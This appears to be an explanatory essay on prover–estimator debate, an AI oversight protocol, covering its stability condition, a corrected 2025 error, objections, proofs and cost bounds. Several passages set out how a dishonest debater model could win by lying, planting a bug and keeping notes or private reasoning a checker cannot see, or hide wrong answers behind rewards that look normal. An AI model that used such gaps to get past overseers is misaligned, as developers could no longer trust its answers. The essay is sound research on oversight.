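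If two-thirds of a large literature supports a conclusion, Bob has to lower his probability for each supporting paper by about 25 percentage points before he can consistently deny the conclusion. A person who checks one of those papers will find that Bob's estimate for it was badly wrong. Prover–estimator debate is therefore much better suited to pooled evidence than to chains of reasoning, even flawless ones.

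Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the condition by comparing it to scientific meta-analysis, where researchers often drop each study in turn to see whether the result changes. Stability is a stricter requirement than passing this check. If 52 of 99 studies support a conclusion, dropping or reversing any one of them leaves the majority intact, but reversing three overturns it, so ρ is 52/3, or about 17.

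The condition is also asymmetric between true and false claims. A false claim of the form "all of these are true" has ρ = 1, because Bob can make it look true only by being wrong about every false part at once. Alice can stably refute a bad proof if she knows a bad step, but she can't stably defend a good one. The reverse holds for claims of the form "at least one of these is true".

Adding more proofs of the same theorem doesn't make the argument stable either. One proof with five steps has ρ = 5. Five such proofs, combined by majority vote, have ρ = 25/3 (about 8.3) when the whole argument is treated as a single split. Bob can overturn the vote by doubting one step in each of three proofs, choosing both the proofs and the steps at random. Pooling reduces ρ when it replaces a chain of steps with evidence that a person can judge directly, but not when each piece of evidence is itself a chain.

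### The error in the 2025 preprint

The June 2025 preprint that introduced prover–estimator debate defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit them in the July 2026 text, and the three later wrote a paper on fractional block sensitivity with Brown-Cohen (Li and colleagues).

In the preprint, Bob went through the subclaims in order, and each answer was drawn at random before he moved on. He gave each subclaim a *conditional* probability, meaning its probability given the answers drawn so far. If Alice then chose that subclaim, its conditional probability became p for the next round. Under the corrected rules, p is the *marginal* probability, meaning the subclaim's probability without conditioning on the other answers.

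A small example shows why conditional probabilities don't work here. Suppose two subclaims are either both true or both false, with equal probability, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each case a probability of one half, which is the best anyone could do. If the draw makes the first subclaim "true", he gives the second a conditional probability of 1. But the draw is only a simulation, so the second subclaim is still true only half the time. Alice pursues it, says that 1 is too high, and gains one half on average when a person judges it. If the draw makes the first subclaim "false", she says that 0 is too low and gains the same amount.

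Alice therefore gains from estimates that match everything the debaters could know. Bob could avoid this by treating the two subclaims as independent, but then he would misjudge a parent claim such as "the two subclaims agree", which is certainly true. With marginal probabilities, the second subclaim enters the next round with an estimated probability of one half, and Alice gains nothing on average.

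The switch to marginal probabilities changed what stability has to guarantee, because the new definition lets Bob correlate his errors however he likes. The old definition covered only distributions in which every conditional probability was within ε of the truth, whatever the earlier answers were. Bob couldn't concentrate his errors under that definition, because a subclaim had to stay nearly certain even after others had come out wrong.

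| | June 2025 preprint | July 2026 correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's errors are measured on | Conditional probabilities | Marginal probabilities |
| Value of ρ | Below 1, and 1/2 in the main theorem | Above 1 |
| Ratio r between stakes | ε(1 − ρ)/4 | 1/ρ |
| Honest Alice's expected payoff | At least (1 − ε) × r^(d+1) | At least r^(d+1) |
| Share of questions on which each condition may fail | ε/(4n) | ε/ρ^(d+1) |
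| Alice's accuracy at equilibrium | Above 1 − 4ε | Above 1 − 5ε |

Here n is the length of the question, and in the preprint the depth was chosen so that r^(d+1) equalled 1/n. The stated accuracy is nearly the same in both versions, but the conditions for it differ. In the preprint, ρ was below 1, so errors had to shrink between the subclaims and the parent claim. Even an argument with one subclaim that settled the parent failed this condition, because an error of ε in the subclaim would remain an error of ε in the parent. The corrected definition allows errors to grow and raises the stakes to compensate. It therefore admits an AND of q subclaims with ρ = q, although the opening reward then becomes very small in a deep debate.

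The old proof also needed the stakes to rise much faster. With ε at 1% and ρ at 1/2, r was 1/800, so the stakes grew 800-fold from one round to the next. In the caffeine debate under the corrected rules, they grow by 50% each round.

### Voting over independent evidence

Few arguments make errors shrink on their own, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues described in the preprint how to turn fragile arguments into stable ones. They adapted John von Neumann's 1956 method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. His method runs several copies of each part and takes a majority vote, so that a few failures don't spread.

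If Bob's distribution makes each of five true claims false with a probability of 10%, independently, their AND fails 41% of the time. If each claim is instead decided by a majority of five independent pieces of evidence, each wrong with a probability of 10%, the majority is wrong only 0.86% of the time, and the AND fails 4.2% of the time. The final error is less than half the 10% error in each piece of evidence, as the preprint's theorem requires.

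The recipe repeats this at every level of the tree, so the numbers of copies multiply. If each vote uses 20 copies, a three-level tree needs 20³ = 8,000 pieces of evidence for every human judgement in the original argument. Each piece must point to the truth with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), whatever the other pieces indicate. Few questions outside controlled experiments could have that much evidence of this kind.

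The protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged. Asking people more questions doesn't establish independence, because it depends on how the pieces of evidence came about. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a note posted online, calculates how much a hidden common cause can reduce reliability. If all the evidence relies on one flawed assumption, each piece is still wrong only as often as the recipe allows, so spot checks reveal nothing unusual. But when one piece is wrong they all are, so the vote is no more reliable than a single piece. Even if any two errors have a correlation of only 0.01, no amount of evidence averages out random error better than 100 independent pieces would.

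The corrected text omits the recipe. The recipe can't work under the new definition, even if the evidence is independent, because stability now depends on the distributions Bob may state, and he can correlate his errors. In the example with 25 pieces of evidence, he can pick one of the five claims at random five-sixths of the time and say that three of its five pieces are wrong. Each piece then has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the AND fails 83% of the time instead of 4.2%, so voting raises ρ from 5 to 8.3.

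An honest prover can't make an argument stable by collecting more evidence for each step. Either the true claim has an argument in which errors grow slowly, or the prover has to accept a large ρ.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, commented on the protocol when Brown-Cohen and Irving presented it on the Alignment Forum in June 2025. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading.

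Her main reason was stability. She read the definition as excluding "any argument structure where errors can accumulate", such as a proof in which every step has to be right. She also said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post, where long, conjunctive honest arguments (ones that need every part to hold) looked just like dishonest ones.

Barnes's objection was correct for the definition she read, which required ρ to be below 1. The corrected definition allows conjunctive arguments, but their ρ grows with the number of parts, so in practice her objection still applies to long arguments of this kind.

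Her point about the original examples also still holds after the correction. An honest Alice could support "RSA-2048 is composite" in two ways. She could argue that the list of intervals is false somewhere. That argument is stable (ρ = 1) but not A-provable, because she doesn't know where the list is false. Or she could defend the test that shows the number is composite, as in Barnes and Christiano's version of the example. She may well know that every step of that defence is correct, which would make it A-provable, but it is not stable because it is an AND of all its steps.

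The physics debates are even harder, because nobody can hand the steps to a computer. If an honest argument tree had 60 claims that all had to hold, Bob could deny the conclusion while doubting each claim by less than 2 percentage points, a difference that human judges would struggle to detect.

Barnes allowed that obfuscation may be rare in practice, either because dishonest arguments of this kind are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because debaters usually have a compact and stable argument for what they know. She thought the debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on separate lines of evidence. As a counterexample to the second reason, she cited Christiano's case of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing translated examples. Such a model may translate a sentence correctly but have no short argument that the translation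 is correct.

Her other hope was for a protocol that detects when the debaters would know which part of an argument was flawed, if any part were. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so they could find a mistake in the proof of a primality test, but not the false interval. Stability doesn't capture this difference, because it depends only on the combining rule and the true answers, not on what the debaters would notice.

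### Whether safety without stability is enough

Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that stability is "required for usefulness, but not for safety". If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, she may fail to earn her reward. But the proof that a suitable Bob can limit a dishonest Alice doesn't assume her argument is stable, so instability never makes lying highly rewarding. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on the case for using debate, asked Barnes whether she had already thought of obfuscated arguments as a threat only to completeness. He suggested that if most people hadn't, the result should change their minds.

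Barnes replied that she had always regarded it as a completeness problem. Soundness alone is easy to get, since a judge can ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was doing that while still rewarding honest arguments that need many steps. Irving agreed with her overall assessment and added that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

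The preprint contained an exception to the rule that safety doesn't depend on stability. If developers used voting to make an argument stable, they changed the question under debate to one about the majority of the evidence. If the evidence wasn't independent, the two questions could have different answers, in which case Alice would mislead the developers by answering the new one correctly. Dropping the voting recipe removed this exception, but also the only general method for making arguments stable.

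Suppose the designer sets ρ at 4 and the proof with 1,000 correct steps is split once, so r is 1/4 and the opening reward is 1/16, or 0.0625. Alice truthfully says that the theorem holds. Bob gives it a probability of 0 and spreads his doubt over the steps. Alice loses the whole opening reward and recovers only 0.001 from the human check. If she had called the theorem false and Bob had replied truthfully, she would have received zero. Honesty still earns her more, but the difference is less than 2% of the opening reward, and any noise in training could easily hide it.

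Alice also can't abstain, because the rules require her to say "true" or "false" at the start. A true claim without a stable argument can therefore lead to a wrong answer rather than no answer. For example, if Bob has learned to give long proofs a probability of 0, Alice gets a higher reward by agreeing with him and calling a true theorem false, at least until he adapts.

Developers could protect themselves by watching Alice's average payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested in the preprint that this payoff shows whether training has succeeded, because a prover who often answers wrongly can't keep it high against a Bob who replies well. The protocol is safe without stability in the sense that a high average is evidence of correct answers, while a low one warns developers that training may have failed.

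The warning is hard to interpret if many true claims lack stable arguments. Suppose the correct answers to 30% of the questions lack them. An Alice who answers every question correctly can then be held to an average opening reward of about 0.7. An Alice who answers only the stable 70% correctly can also earn about 0.7. A developer couldn't tell the two apart by their rewards, so a cautious one would have to reject both. Restricting training to questions with stable arguments would help, but someone would have to know in advance which questions those are.

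So the reply is correct about the theorem, but it doesn't answer Barnes. If most of the questions that matter had stable arguments, losing the rest would be tolerable. If the questions that matter most depend on long chains of reasoning, developers would either go without answers or get them from a system that debate hadn't checked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the problem of true claims that have only unstable arguments, but nobody has measured how common such claims are.

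Pfau proposed starting with debates over whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, in which the debaters could see the proof but the judge couldn't. A dishonest debater could offer a different, valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or standard. He chose the task as a stand-in for research advice and admitted that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-informed, trained judges and to require that debate produce the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline.

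A better protocol of the same kind wouldn't let a checker verify unstable arguments with few human judgements. Li and colleagues consider a checker who can see the whole tree of claims, has an honest Bob to help, and may ask for m human judgements. If the tree has d levels of splits, every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different, then some set of changed human answers reverses the main claim while altering the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. To be right 90% of the time, the checker therefore needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d judgements. For a proof split into ten parts at each of four levels, that is at least 8,000 of the 10,000 possible judgements.

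This limit applies when human judgement is a black box, and it counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's. It applies to a given tree, so a different argument for the same claim may take fewer queries to check. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might avoid the limit by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes's mathematicians show that kind of ability when they spot a bad lemma without checking every line, but no one has yet turned it into a protocol with a proof.

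## How an estimator defends itself without solving the subclaims

In the factoring example, Alice claims that none of her q intervals contains a factor of x. Bob knows that exactly one does, but not which, so he gives each interval a 1/q chance of containing it. As with the giant Python function, these probabilities are consistent with the probability of 0 he gave her main claim that x is prime, so Alice earns nothing in this round.

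Suppose there are ten intervals, and Alice pursues one. It enters the next round with a 0.9 probability of containing no factor, and she splits it into ten smaller intervals. Bob now gives a probability of 0.9 that none of them contains a factor and 0.01 that any particular one does, so his probabilities are consistent again. After six levels, a person checks a tiny interval to which Bob gave a one in a million chance of containing the factor. If Alice has said that his probability of "no factor" is too low, she nearly always gains a millionth, but once in a million debates she loses almost 1, so her average gain is zero.

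Alice can guess the direction of Bob's errors correctly almost every time, as she does here. Brown-Cohen and Irving described her guesses as no better than a coin flip, which is true of her average reward but not always of her accuracy.

Spreading the doubt evenly isn't always safe. Alice could split the numbers from 2 to √x into even and odd ones and claim that neither group contains a factor. If Bob gives each claim a probability of one half, she can challenge his probability for the even numbers as too low. A person can see from the last digit that x is odd, so it has no even factors, and Alice gains one half every time. Bob could easily have allowed for this pattern. To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to show that he can allow for every pattern Alice is able to use, without finding the factor.

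### What it means that Alice can't tell the difference

Let x be all the information the debaters have in a given round: the question, the current claim, its subclaims and Bob's earlier probability. Let z be a set of answers, one for each subclaim. Let g(x) be the correct set of answers, and let h(x) be Bob's distribution over the 2^q possible sets. A *test* φ takes x, z and h(x) and returns a number from −1 to 1. Its input doesn't reveal whether z is the correct set or a random draw from Bob's distribution.

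Bob's probabilities are *(δ, F)-indistinguishable* from the truth if every test φ in a family F satisfies

|E[φ(x, z, h(x))] with z from g(x) − E[φ(x, z, h(x))] with z from h(x)| < δ.

E is the average over the situations x that arise in debates. In prover–estimator debate, F contains every test that a small program can compute with a few calls to Alice. One such test returns 1 if the subclaim Alice would pursue is true and 0 if false. If 80% of the subclaims she pursues are true but Bob gives them an average probability of 90%, the two averages differ by 0.1, so Bob fails if δ is 0.05.

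Dwork, Kim and colleagues introduced this standard in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) for algorithms that predict individual outcomes, such as whether a patient will survive for five years. Nobody can observe a single patient's probability of survival, only whether the patient survived. They therefore imagine a medical board that receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn from the algorithm's predictions. The algorithm passes if the board can't tell which it received. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive, half are certain to die, and no feasible computation separates the two groups. Predicting 50% for everyone then passes, although it is 50 percentage points off for every patient. Bob's even spread over the intervals is the same kind of prediction.

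The 2020 definition covers only outcomes with two values. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended it to outcomes with many possible values. Debate needs this extension because q subclaims have 2^q possible sets of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use nearly the same definition, but their tests can return any number between −1 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1.

For two-valued outcomes, the standard is closely tied to *multicalibration*. Predictions are multicalibrated if they are right on average within every group that the tests can pick out, so that among the people in each group who were given a 90% chance of survival, about 90% survive. An indistinguishable Bob is hard to exploit for the same reason, since about 90% of the subclaims he gave 0.9 are true however Alice chooses which ones to pursue.

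How hard the standard is to meet depends heavily on how closely the board can inspect the algorithm. If the board sees only the predictions for the patients in its sample, some predictor of size O(s/ε²) always passes every test of size s, where ε is the permitted gap. If the board can also query the algorithm m times about other patients, the best construction Dwork and colleagues found has size s × m^O(1/ε²). They also showed that some growth of this kind is unavoidable, assuming there is no fast way to count cliques (groups of points that are all linked to each other) in a network.

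Debate falls under the easier case because Alice sees Bob's probabilities only for the claims under discussion. If developers let her question copies of Bob about other claims before she chose a claim, a small Bob might no longer be enough.

### Correcting Bob one test at a time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's probabilities with a procedure they call Algorithm 1:

1. Give all 2^q sets of answers the same probability.
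2. Look for a test whose average on the true answers differs by at least δ from its average on Bob's draws. If there is none, stop.
3. If the test's average is higher on the true answers, add a small multiple of the test's value to Bob's probability for each set of answers. If it is lower, subtract the same amount.
4. The results may be negative or fail to add up to 1. Replace them with the nearest valid probabilities and go back to step 2.

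In the example of even and odd numbers, Alice has made two claims, so there are four possible sets of answers: the factor is in the even group, the odd group, both or neither. Bob may wrongly allow for the last two. One test returns 1 if exactly one group contains a factor, and −1 otherwise. Another returns 1 if the even group contains none, and −1 otherwise. Both return 1 on the true answers. The table shows the first four corrections when each one adds or subtracts 0.25. The last column is the sum of the squared differences between Bob's probabilities and the truth.

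| | Gap found | Even only | Odd only | Neither | Both | Squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| "Exactly one group" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "None in the even group" | 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| "Exactly one group" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| "None in the even group" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.03 |

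The second correction raises the probability of "neither" as well as "odd only", because its test ignores the odd group. It also lowers "both" to −0.25. The nearest valid distribution sets "both" to zero and takes about 0.08 from each of the other three. Repeating the two tests then moves nearly all the probability to "odd only", the correct answer.

If Alice had split a range into two intervals that no feasible test could tell apart, the procedure would have stopped after the first correction, with half the probability on each. Bob's error would be as large as it was at that point in the table, but Alice couldn't exploit it.

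### Why the corrections run out

Algorithm 1 is a case of *online gradient descent*, a standard method for making a series of choices when the penalty for each choice is known only afterwards. Here the choice is Bob's current distribution, and the penalty is the gap that the next test finds. *Regret* is the average penalty minus the average penalty of some fixed alternative. If the alternative is the truth, its penalty is always zero, so Bob's regret is his average penalty.

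The general theorem about online gradient descent limits Bob's regret after N corrections to 3√(2^q/N). But the procedure makes a correction only when a test has found a gap of at least δ, so his average penalty is at least δ. Therefore

δ ≤ 3√(2^q/N), and so N ≤ 9 × 2^q/δ².

The procedure has to stop after O(2^q/δ²) corrections.

The squared distance in the table shows this more directly. Averaged over all situations, it starts below 1. A correction of size s, made with a test that found a gap of at least δ, lowers it by at least 2sδ and adds back at most s² × 2^q. If s is δ/2^q, the net reduction is at least δ²/2^q. Moving to the nearest valid probabilities never increases the distance, because the truth is a valid distribution. Since the distance can't go below zero, there can be at most 2^q/δ² corrections.

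Neither calculation depends on how hard the true answers are to compute. The limit on Bob's corrections depends only on the number of subclaims and how large a gap he can tolerate.

### How large Bob has to be

The finished Bob is essentially a list of these corrections. Given a new claim and its subclaims, he starts with equal probabilities and applies every correction in turn. For each one, he evaluates a test on all 2^q sets of answers, so he makes O(2^(2q)/δ²) evaluations in total. A test takes up to about n × q elementary steps, where n is the length of the question, and calls Alice q times.

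Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow another factor of 2^q for stating the whole joint distribution, which brings Bob's size to O(q × 2^(3q) × n/δ²) in each round. (The 2025 preprint, in which he gave one conditional probability at a time, had 2^(2q) instead.) They then set δ = η/(2d + 1), where η is the most that Alice may gain over the whole debate from the remaining flaws in Bob's probabilities. Substituting this value gives the bound in their main theorem:

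O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²).

Each additional subclaim multiplies the bound by roughly eight, so a designer has to keep q fixed as questions get longer. For a given η, the bound grows much more slowly with depth, which contributes only d² even though the full tree of claims has q^d leaves. However, η has to shrink along with the opening reward in deeper debates. The size counts the gates in a circuit, and any gate may be a complete run of Alice. Bob's computation is therefore a multiple of hers, and the theorem doesn't establish how powerful either debater is.

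Like Algorithm 1, the procedure in *Beyond Bernoulli* starts with a uniform distribution and corrects it with one test after another, but it multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them. The computation it needs grows only linearly with the number of possible sets of answers, but also grows with the logarithm of the number of possible provers. For neural networks, that logarithm is about as large as the number of weights. Ten subclaims have 1,024 possible sets of answers, while a model can have billions of weights, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted computation that grows quadratically with the number of sets of answers to avoid any dependence on the number of possible provers.

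Bob's circuit may not need to be nearly as large as the bound. A formula that spreads the doubt evenly is almost enough against Alice's intervals. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a matching lower limit on his size exists when ρ is constant. The ρ^d limit proved by Li and colleagues doesn't settle how large Bob's circuit has to be, because it applies to the number of queries to human judgement. The lower limits in *Outcome Indistinguishability* don't settle it either, because they concern tests that can query the predictor freely.

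### Why lying earns Alice so little

The soundness proof fixes Alice's strategy and constructs Bob's round by round, starting from the opening. Algorithm 1 first produces Bob's probabilities for the main claims. These probabilities and Alice's choices determine which claims reach the next round and how often. The algorithm then runs again on that distribution of claims, and this repeats through the last split.

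At the opening, Alice receives r^(d+1) if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer. A small program can compute this reward with one call to Alice, so the reward is one of the tests. Replacing Bob's draw with the correct answer therefore changes the average reward by less than δ, so Alice's average opening reward is at most r^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus δ.

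In round k, the prover receives r^k × s × (outcome − p), where s is her choice of +1, −1 or 0, and p is the probability the estimator earlier gave the current claim. The proof limits this reward in two steps.

- **Replace Bob's drawn answers with the true ones.** The reward is again one of the tests, so its average changes by less than δ.
- **Compare p with the truth.** With true answers to the subclaims, the combining rule gives the true value of the current claim. The reward is now r^k × (her number) × (truth − p). Bob stated p one round earlier, when this claim was one of several subclaims. The average reward is therefore the gap found by a test on that earlier round, which takes the answer to the subclaim Alice pursues and multiplies it by r^k and her number. Bob's probabilities were indistinguishable there too, so the gap is less than δ.

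Each round therefore earns Alice less than 2δ on average. The human check involves no new draw from Bob, so only the second step applies and she earns at most δ. Over the whole debate, her expected payoff is below

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The printed sum leaves out the δ for the human check, which doesn't affect the bound in O-notation. With the payoffs of the caffeine debate (ρ = 1.5, d = 1), an Alice who answers 70% of questions correctly can average at most 0.311 + η, while one who is always right and has stable arguments can average 0.444.

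### A small estimator that nobody knows how to build

The theorem proves that a Bob of limited size exists, but it gives no practical way to find him. Algorithm 1 chooses corrections by comparing Bob's draws with the true answers to Alice's subclaims. Computing those answers may take exponential time, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their algorithm "cannot be run". They use it only to show that the list of corrections is short. Doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, gives the honest debater an explicit strategy.

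Finding the right tests is less of an obstacle for the estimator than not knowing whether the subclaims are true. The soundness proof uses only two tests in each round after the opening, and both follow directly from Alice's strategy.

Dwork and colleagues could assume access to samples of real outcomes. A hospital, for example, eventually learns which patients survived, and the learning procedure can use its records. But nobody knows which interval contains the factor of RSA-2048. Developers could make solved examples of other factoring problems by multiplying primes they had chosen, but for the hash-function puzzles that Brown-Cohen and Irving discussed in 2024, even one solved example is too hard to make. Where solved examples are easy to make, they would still have to resemble the subclaims that Alice raises.

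In an actual debate, Bob has to learn from his payoffs, which contain some information about the truth. The theorem proves that a small Bob exists, but it doesn't show that training on these payoffs leads to him.

In his exchange with Barnes under the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Jacob Pfau also asked whether the mere existence of small circuits for Bob might be too weak to matter in practice. Nobody in the thread addressed this, which leaves a large gap in the case for using the protocol. The theorem removes one reason to expect failure, which is that no Bob with a feasible amount of computation could withstand an obfuscated argument. At present, only experiments can show whether developers can train a Bob that can.

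### One prover and an average over questions

Indistinguishability is measured on average, so Bob can be badly wrong in rare cases. If δ is 0.001, he may be completely wrong in nearly one situation in a thousand, and Alice may know which situations those are. For example, she might reliably mislead him about one rare disease while her average gain over all medical questions stayed within the limit, so the theorem gives little protection to a developer who cares about that disease.

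Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that an average-case analysis is necessary, but leave a formal proof of this as an open problem. Li and colleagues have since obtained a guarantee for each individual question, on the same class of problems, with a protocol in which Bob picks a subclaim at random using calculated odds. Debate on these problems is therefore not limited to average-case guarantees in general, though a protocol in which Bob must state probabilities that Alice can't exploit may still be.

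The guarantee also applies only to one fixed Alice. Suppose Bob has learned to allow for the difference between even and odd numbers, but a new Alice sorts the possible factors into three groups by their remainder after division by 3. She makes a separate claim for each group, that it contains no factor of x, and Bob gives each claim a probability of 2/3. Alice challenges the estimate for the multiples of 3 as too low. A person adds up the digits of x and sees that 3 doesn't divide it, so Alice gains 1/3. Algorithm 1 would quickly correct this mistake, but only after someone had specified that Alice splits numbers this way.

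One set of opening probabilities could in principle withstand a large family of provers, because the limit on corrections stays the same however many tests there are. But in later rounds, each prover raises different subclaims, and probabilities that are right on average for one collection can be wrong for another. This ties Bob to a single Alice. Li and colleagues say that his winning strategy depends on hers "in a potentially complicated way".

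### Flaws that only Alice can see

The theorem lets Bob call Alice's strategy at every gate, which protects him against some flaws that he couldn't find himself. Suppose Alice has planted a bug in one of ten functions, and Bob gives each function a 0.99 probability of working. She plans to pursue the broken one, say that 0.99 is too high, and gain 0.99 when a person sees the bug. But Bob can first show his probabilities to a copy of Alice and observe which function it attacks and in which direction. If the copy says a probability is too high, one of the corrections in Algorithm 1 would lower it, so Bob doesn't have to find the bug by reading the code.

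This works because the theorem treats Alice as a function that Bob can call with the same input she receives. A real language model might have planted the bug in an earlier session and kept notes about it, or worked out the plan in private reasoning. A fresh copy without those notes or that reasoning couldn't identify which function in the code to attack, so Bob would learn nothing from calling it.

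Gurkenglas asked about a case of this kind, in which Alice knows of a flaw and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol is for debaters with the same knowledge, and Gurkenglas objected that this assumption didn't seem to appear anywhere. Irving answered that the set of strategies A in the formal model stands for the heuristics the debaters share, and suggested that he and his colleagues hadn't stated the point because they had taken it for granted for years. He wrote that any result of this type needs "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant".

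The proof assumes this condition, which is hard to meet if a developer uses an older, more trusted model as Bob to check a stronger Alice. The size bound would still hold if the older model could call the stronger one as often as the proof requires. Without those calls, the theorem gives no reason to think that the older model could keep up with Alice.

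## What the bounds cost in numbers

A developer using debate needs computation for each debate, enough debates for training, and human judgements. On suitable arguments, prover–estimator debate needs far fewer debates and human judgements than older recursive debate. But for any argument of practical size, the proved limit on Bob's computation is higher than the computation needed to check every leaf.

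### Four approaches side by side

The table is for an argument that forms a tree of width q and depth d, which takes T steps, or about q^d, to write out in full. As before, n is the length of the question, l is the length of one query to a person, and K measures how sensitive a program is to small errors in human answers. In naive recursion, Bob chooses which subclaim to dispute, as in the factoring example. The *reward gap* is the difference in the prover's expected payoff between truthful and false answers when the largest stake is 1. The table omits constant factors.

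| | Honest debaters' computation | The judge's part in one debate | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbounded debate (2018) | No limit, and often exponential in n | A polynomial-time check | 1 |
| Naive recursion | Bob guesses, or searches up to q^d leaves | 1 human judgement | 1/q^d if Bob guesses |
| Doubly-efficient debate, consistent judge | T log T each | l log T time and at most 1 human judgement | 1 |
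| Doubly-efficient debate, varying judgement | K²T log T each | K² + l log T time and about K² human judgements | At least 1/5 |
| Prover–estimator debate | Alice answers about qd subclaims; Bob makes up to q·2^(3q)·n·d³/η² calls to her | d uses of the combining rule and 1 human judgement | 1/ρ^(d+1) |

Doubly-efficient debate has the best figures in the table when someone can write out the argument and human judgement is consistent. Prover–estimator debate is meant for arguments where T is too large for anyone to write out the argument.

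In unbounded debate, the judge can do much less work than the 2018 theorem required. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that for every problem such debates can decide, the judge needs to read only about log n bits. They put this at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, which is roughly the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit of the input. Their upper limit on the number of bits read is three more than the logarithm of the size of the judge's circuit, so a judge with a trillion gates might need 43 bits. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computation and leaves open whether the judge can read so little when the debaters' computation is limited.

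### How accurate Bob has to be

The limit on Bob's computation contains η, the most that Alice may gain over a whole debate from flaws in his probabilities. The soundness theorem holds for any η, but it is useful only if η is small compared with the opening reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). Otherwise, Alice could give a false answer and make up for the lost opening reward by exploiting Bob's errors.

The equilibrium theorem, Theorem 6.2 in the corrected text, therefore sets

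η = ε/ρ^(d+1).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this η in their guarantee that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at equilibrium. When ε is 10%, the guaranteed probability is only above 50%, so a developer can't save much computation by increasing ε.

Putting this η into the limit on Bob's circuit for one round, derived in the previous section, gives

q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² = q·2^(3q)·n·d²·ρ^(2(d+1))/ε².

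Before the substitution, the limit seemed to grow only as d² with depth. In fact, each extra level also multiplies it by ρ².

### Two arguments of twenty levels

Bob has to produce new probabilities in every round, so the table has d³ instead of d². Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the computation per debate as a polynomial saving over the q^d steps of the full argument when ρ is far below q. If η stayed fixed as debates got deeper, any ρ would eventually give a saving, because d³ grows much more slowly than q^d. But with the η that the equilibrium theorem requires, the computation grows as ρ^(2d), so there is a saving only if ρ² is below q.

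Two examples show how much this matters. The first is a correct proof of about a million steps, which Alice repeatedly splits in half. Both halves must be right, so q and ρ are both 2. The second is a tree in which each claim is true if at least two of its three subclaims are. All three are always true in this example, so q is 3 and ρ is 1.5. Both trees have 20 levels, and ε is 1%. The calculation sets the hidden constants to 1 and leaves out n, since checking a leaf could also take about n steps.

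| | Halved proof | Unanimous majorities of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves, q^d | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 |
| Reward gap, 1/ρ^(d+1) | 1 in 2,097,152 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| ρ^(2(d+1)) | 4.4 trillion | 25 million |
| q·2^(3q)·d² | 51,200 | 614,400 |
| 1/ε² | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Limit on Bob's circuit in one round | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit divided by the number of leaves | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 44 million |

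The halved proof gives no saving at any depth, because ρ² is 4 and q is only 2. Doubly-efficient debate can handle a written proof of this length with tens of millions of elementary operations per debater.

For the majorities, ρ² is 2.25, which is below 3, so the limit grows more slowly than the tree, roughly as the number of leaves to the power 0.74. But the limit starts so far above the number of leaves that, counting all the rounds of a debate, it falls below that number only at a depth of 110. The tree then has about 3 × 10⁵² leaves, and the reward gap is about 1 in 3.5 × 10¹⁹. A developer could neither check that many leaves nor train on such a small gap.

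Pooling more evidence in one split through a wider majority makes an argument more stable, but it also makes the limit on Bob's computation exponentially larger. With five, seven or nine unanimous subclaims at each split, the saving begins at depths of 59, 47 and 42 respectively, where the tree still has more than 10³⁹ leaves. A majority of 99 studies is very stable when all of them agree, with a ρ of 1.98, but q·2^(3q) is then about 10⁹¹.

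The most favourable arguments are those in which errors hardly grow, so that ρ is barely above 1. This happens, for example, when every claim splits into two true subclaims, either of which would be enough to establish it. The saving then begins at about 36 levels, or 69 billion leaves. An argument of that size is conceivable, but it is unusual for every claim in an argument to have two sufficient supports.

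The June 2025 preprint also claimed a polynomial saving, but only with an enormous constant. The full argument had about n^c steps, and η was proportional to ε/n, so the computation per debate grew as n³ and a saving required c above 3. The width q was on the order of c·(8/ε)^c. With c = 4 and ε = 1%, that is about 1.6 trillion subclaims at every split, and the factor 2^(2q) in Bob's computation has about a trillion digits. The corrected version allows a width of 2 or 3.

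### What an upper limit leaves open

These figures are upper limits, so Bob may not need to be this large. Spreading doubt evenly is almost enough against Alice's intervals, and a trained model may find similar shortcuts for other arguments.

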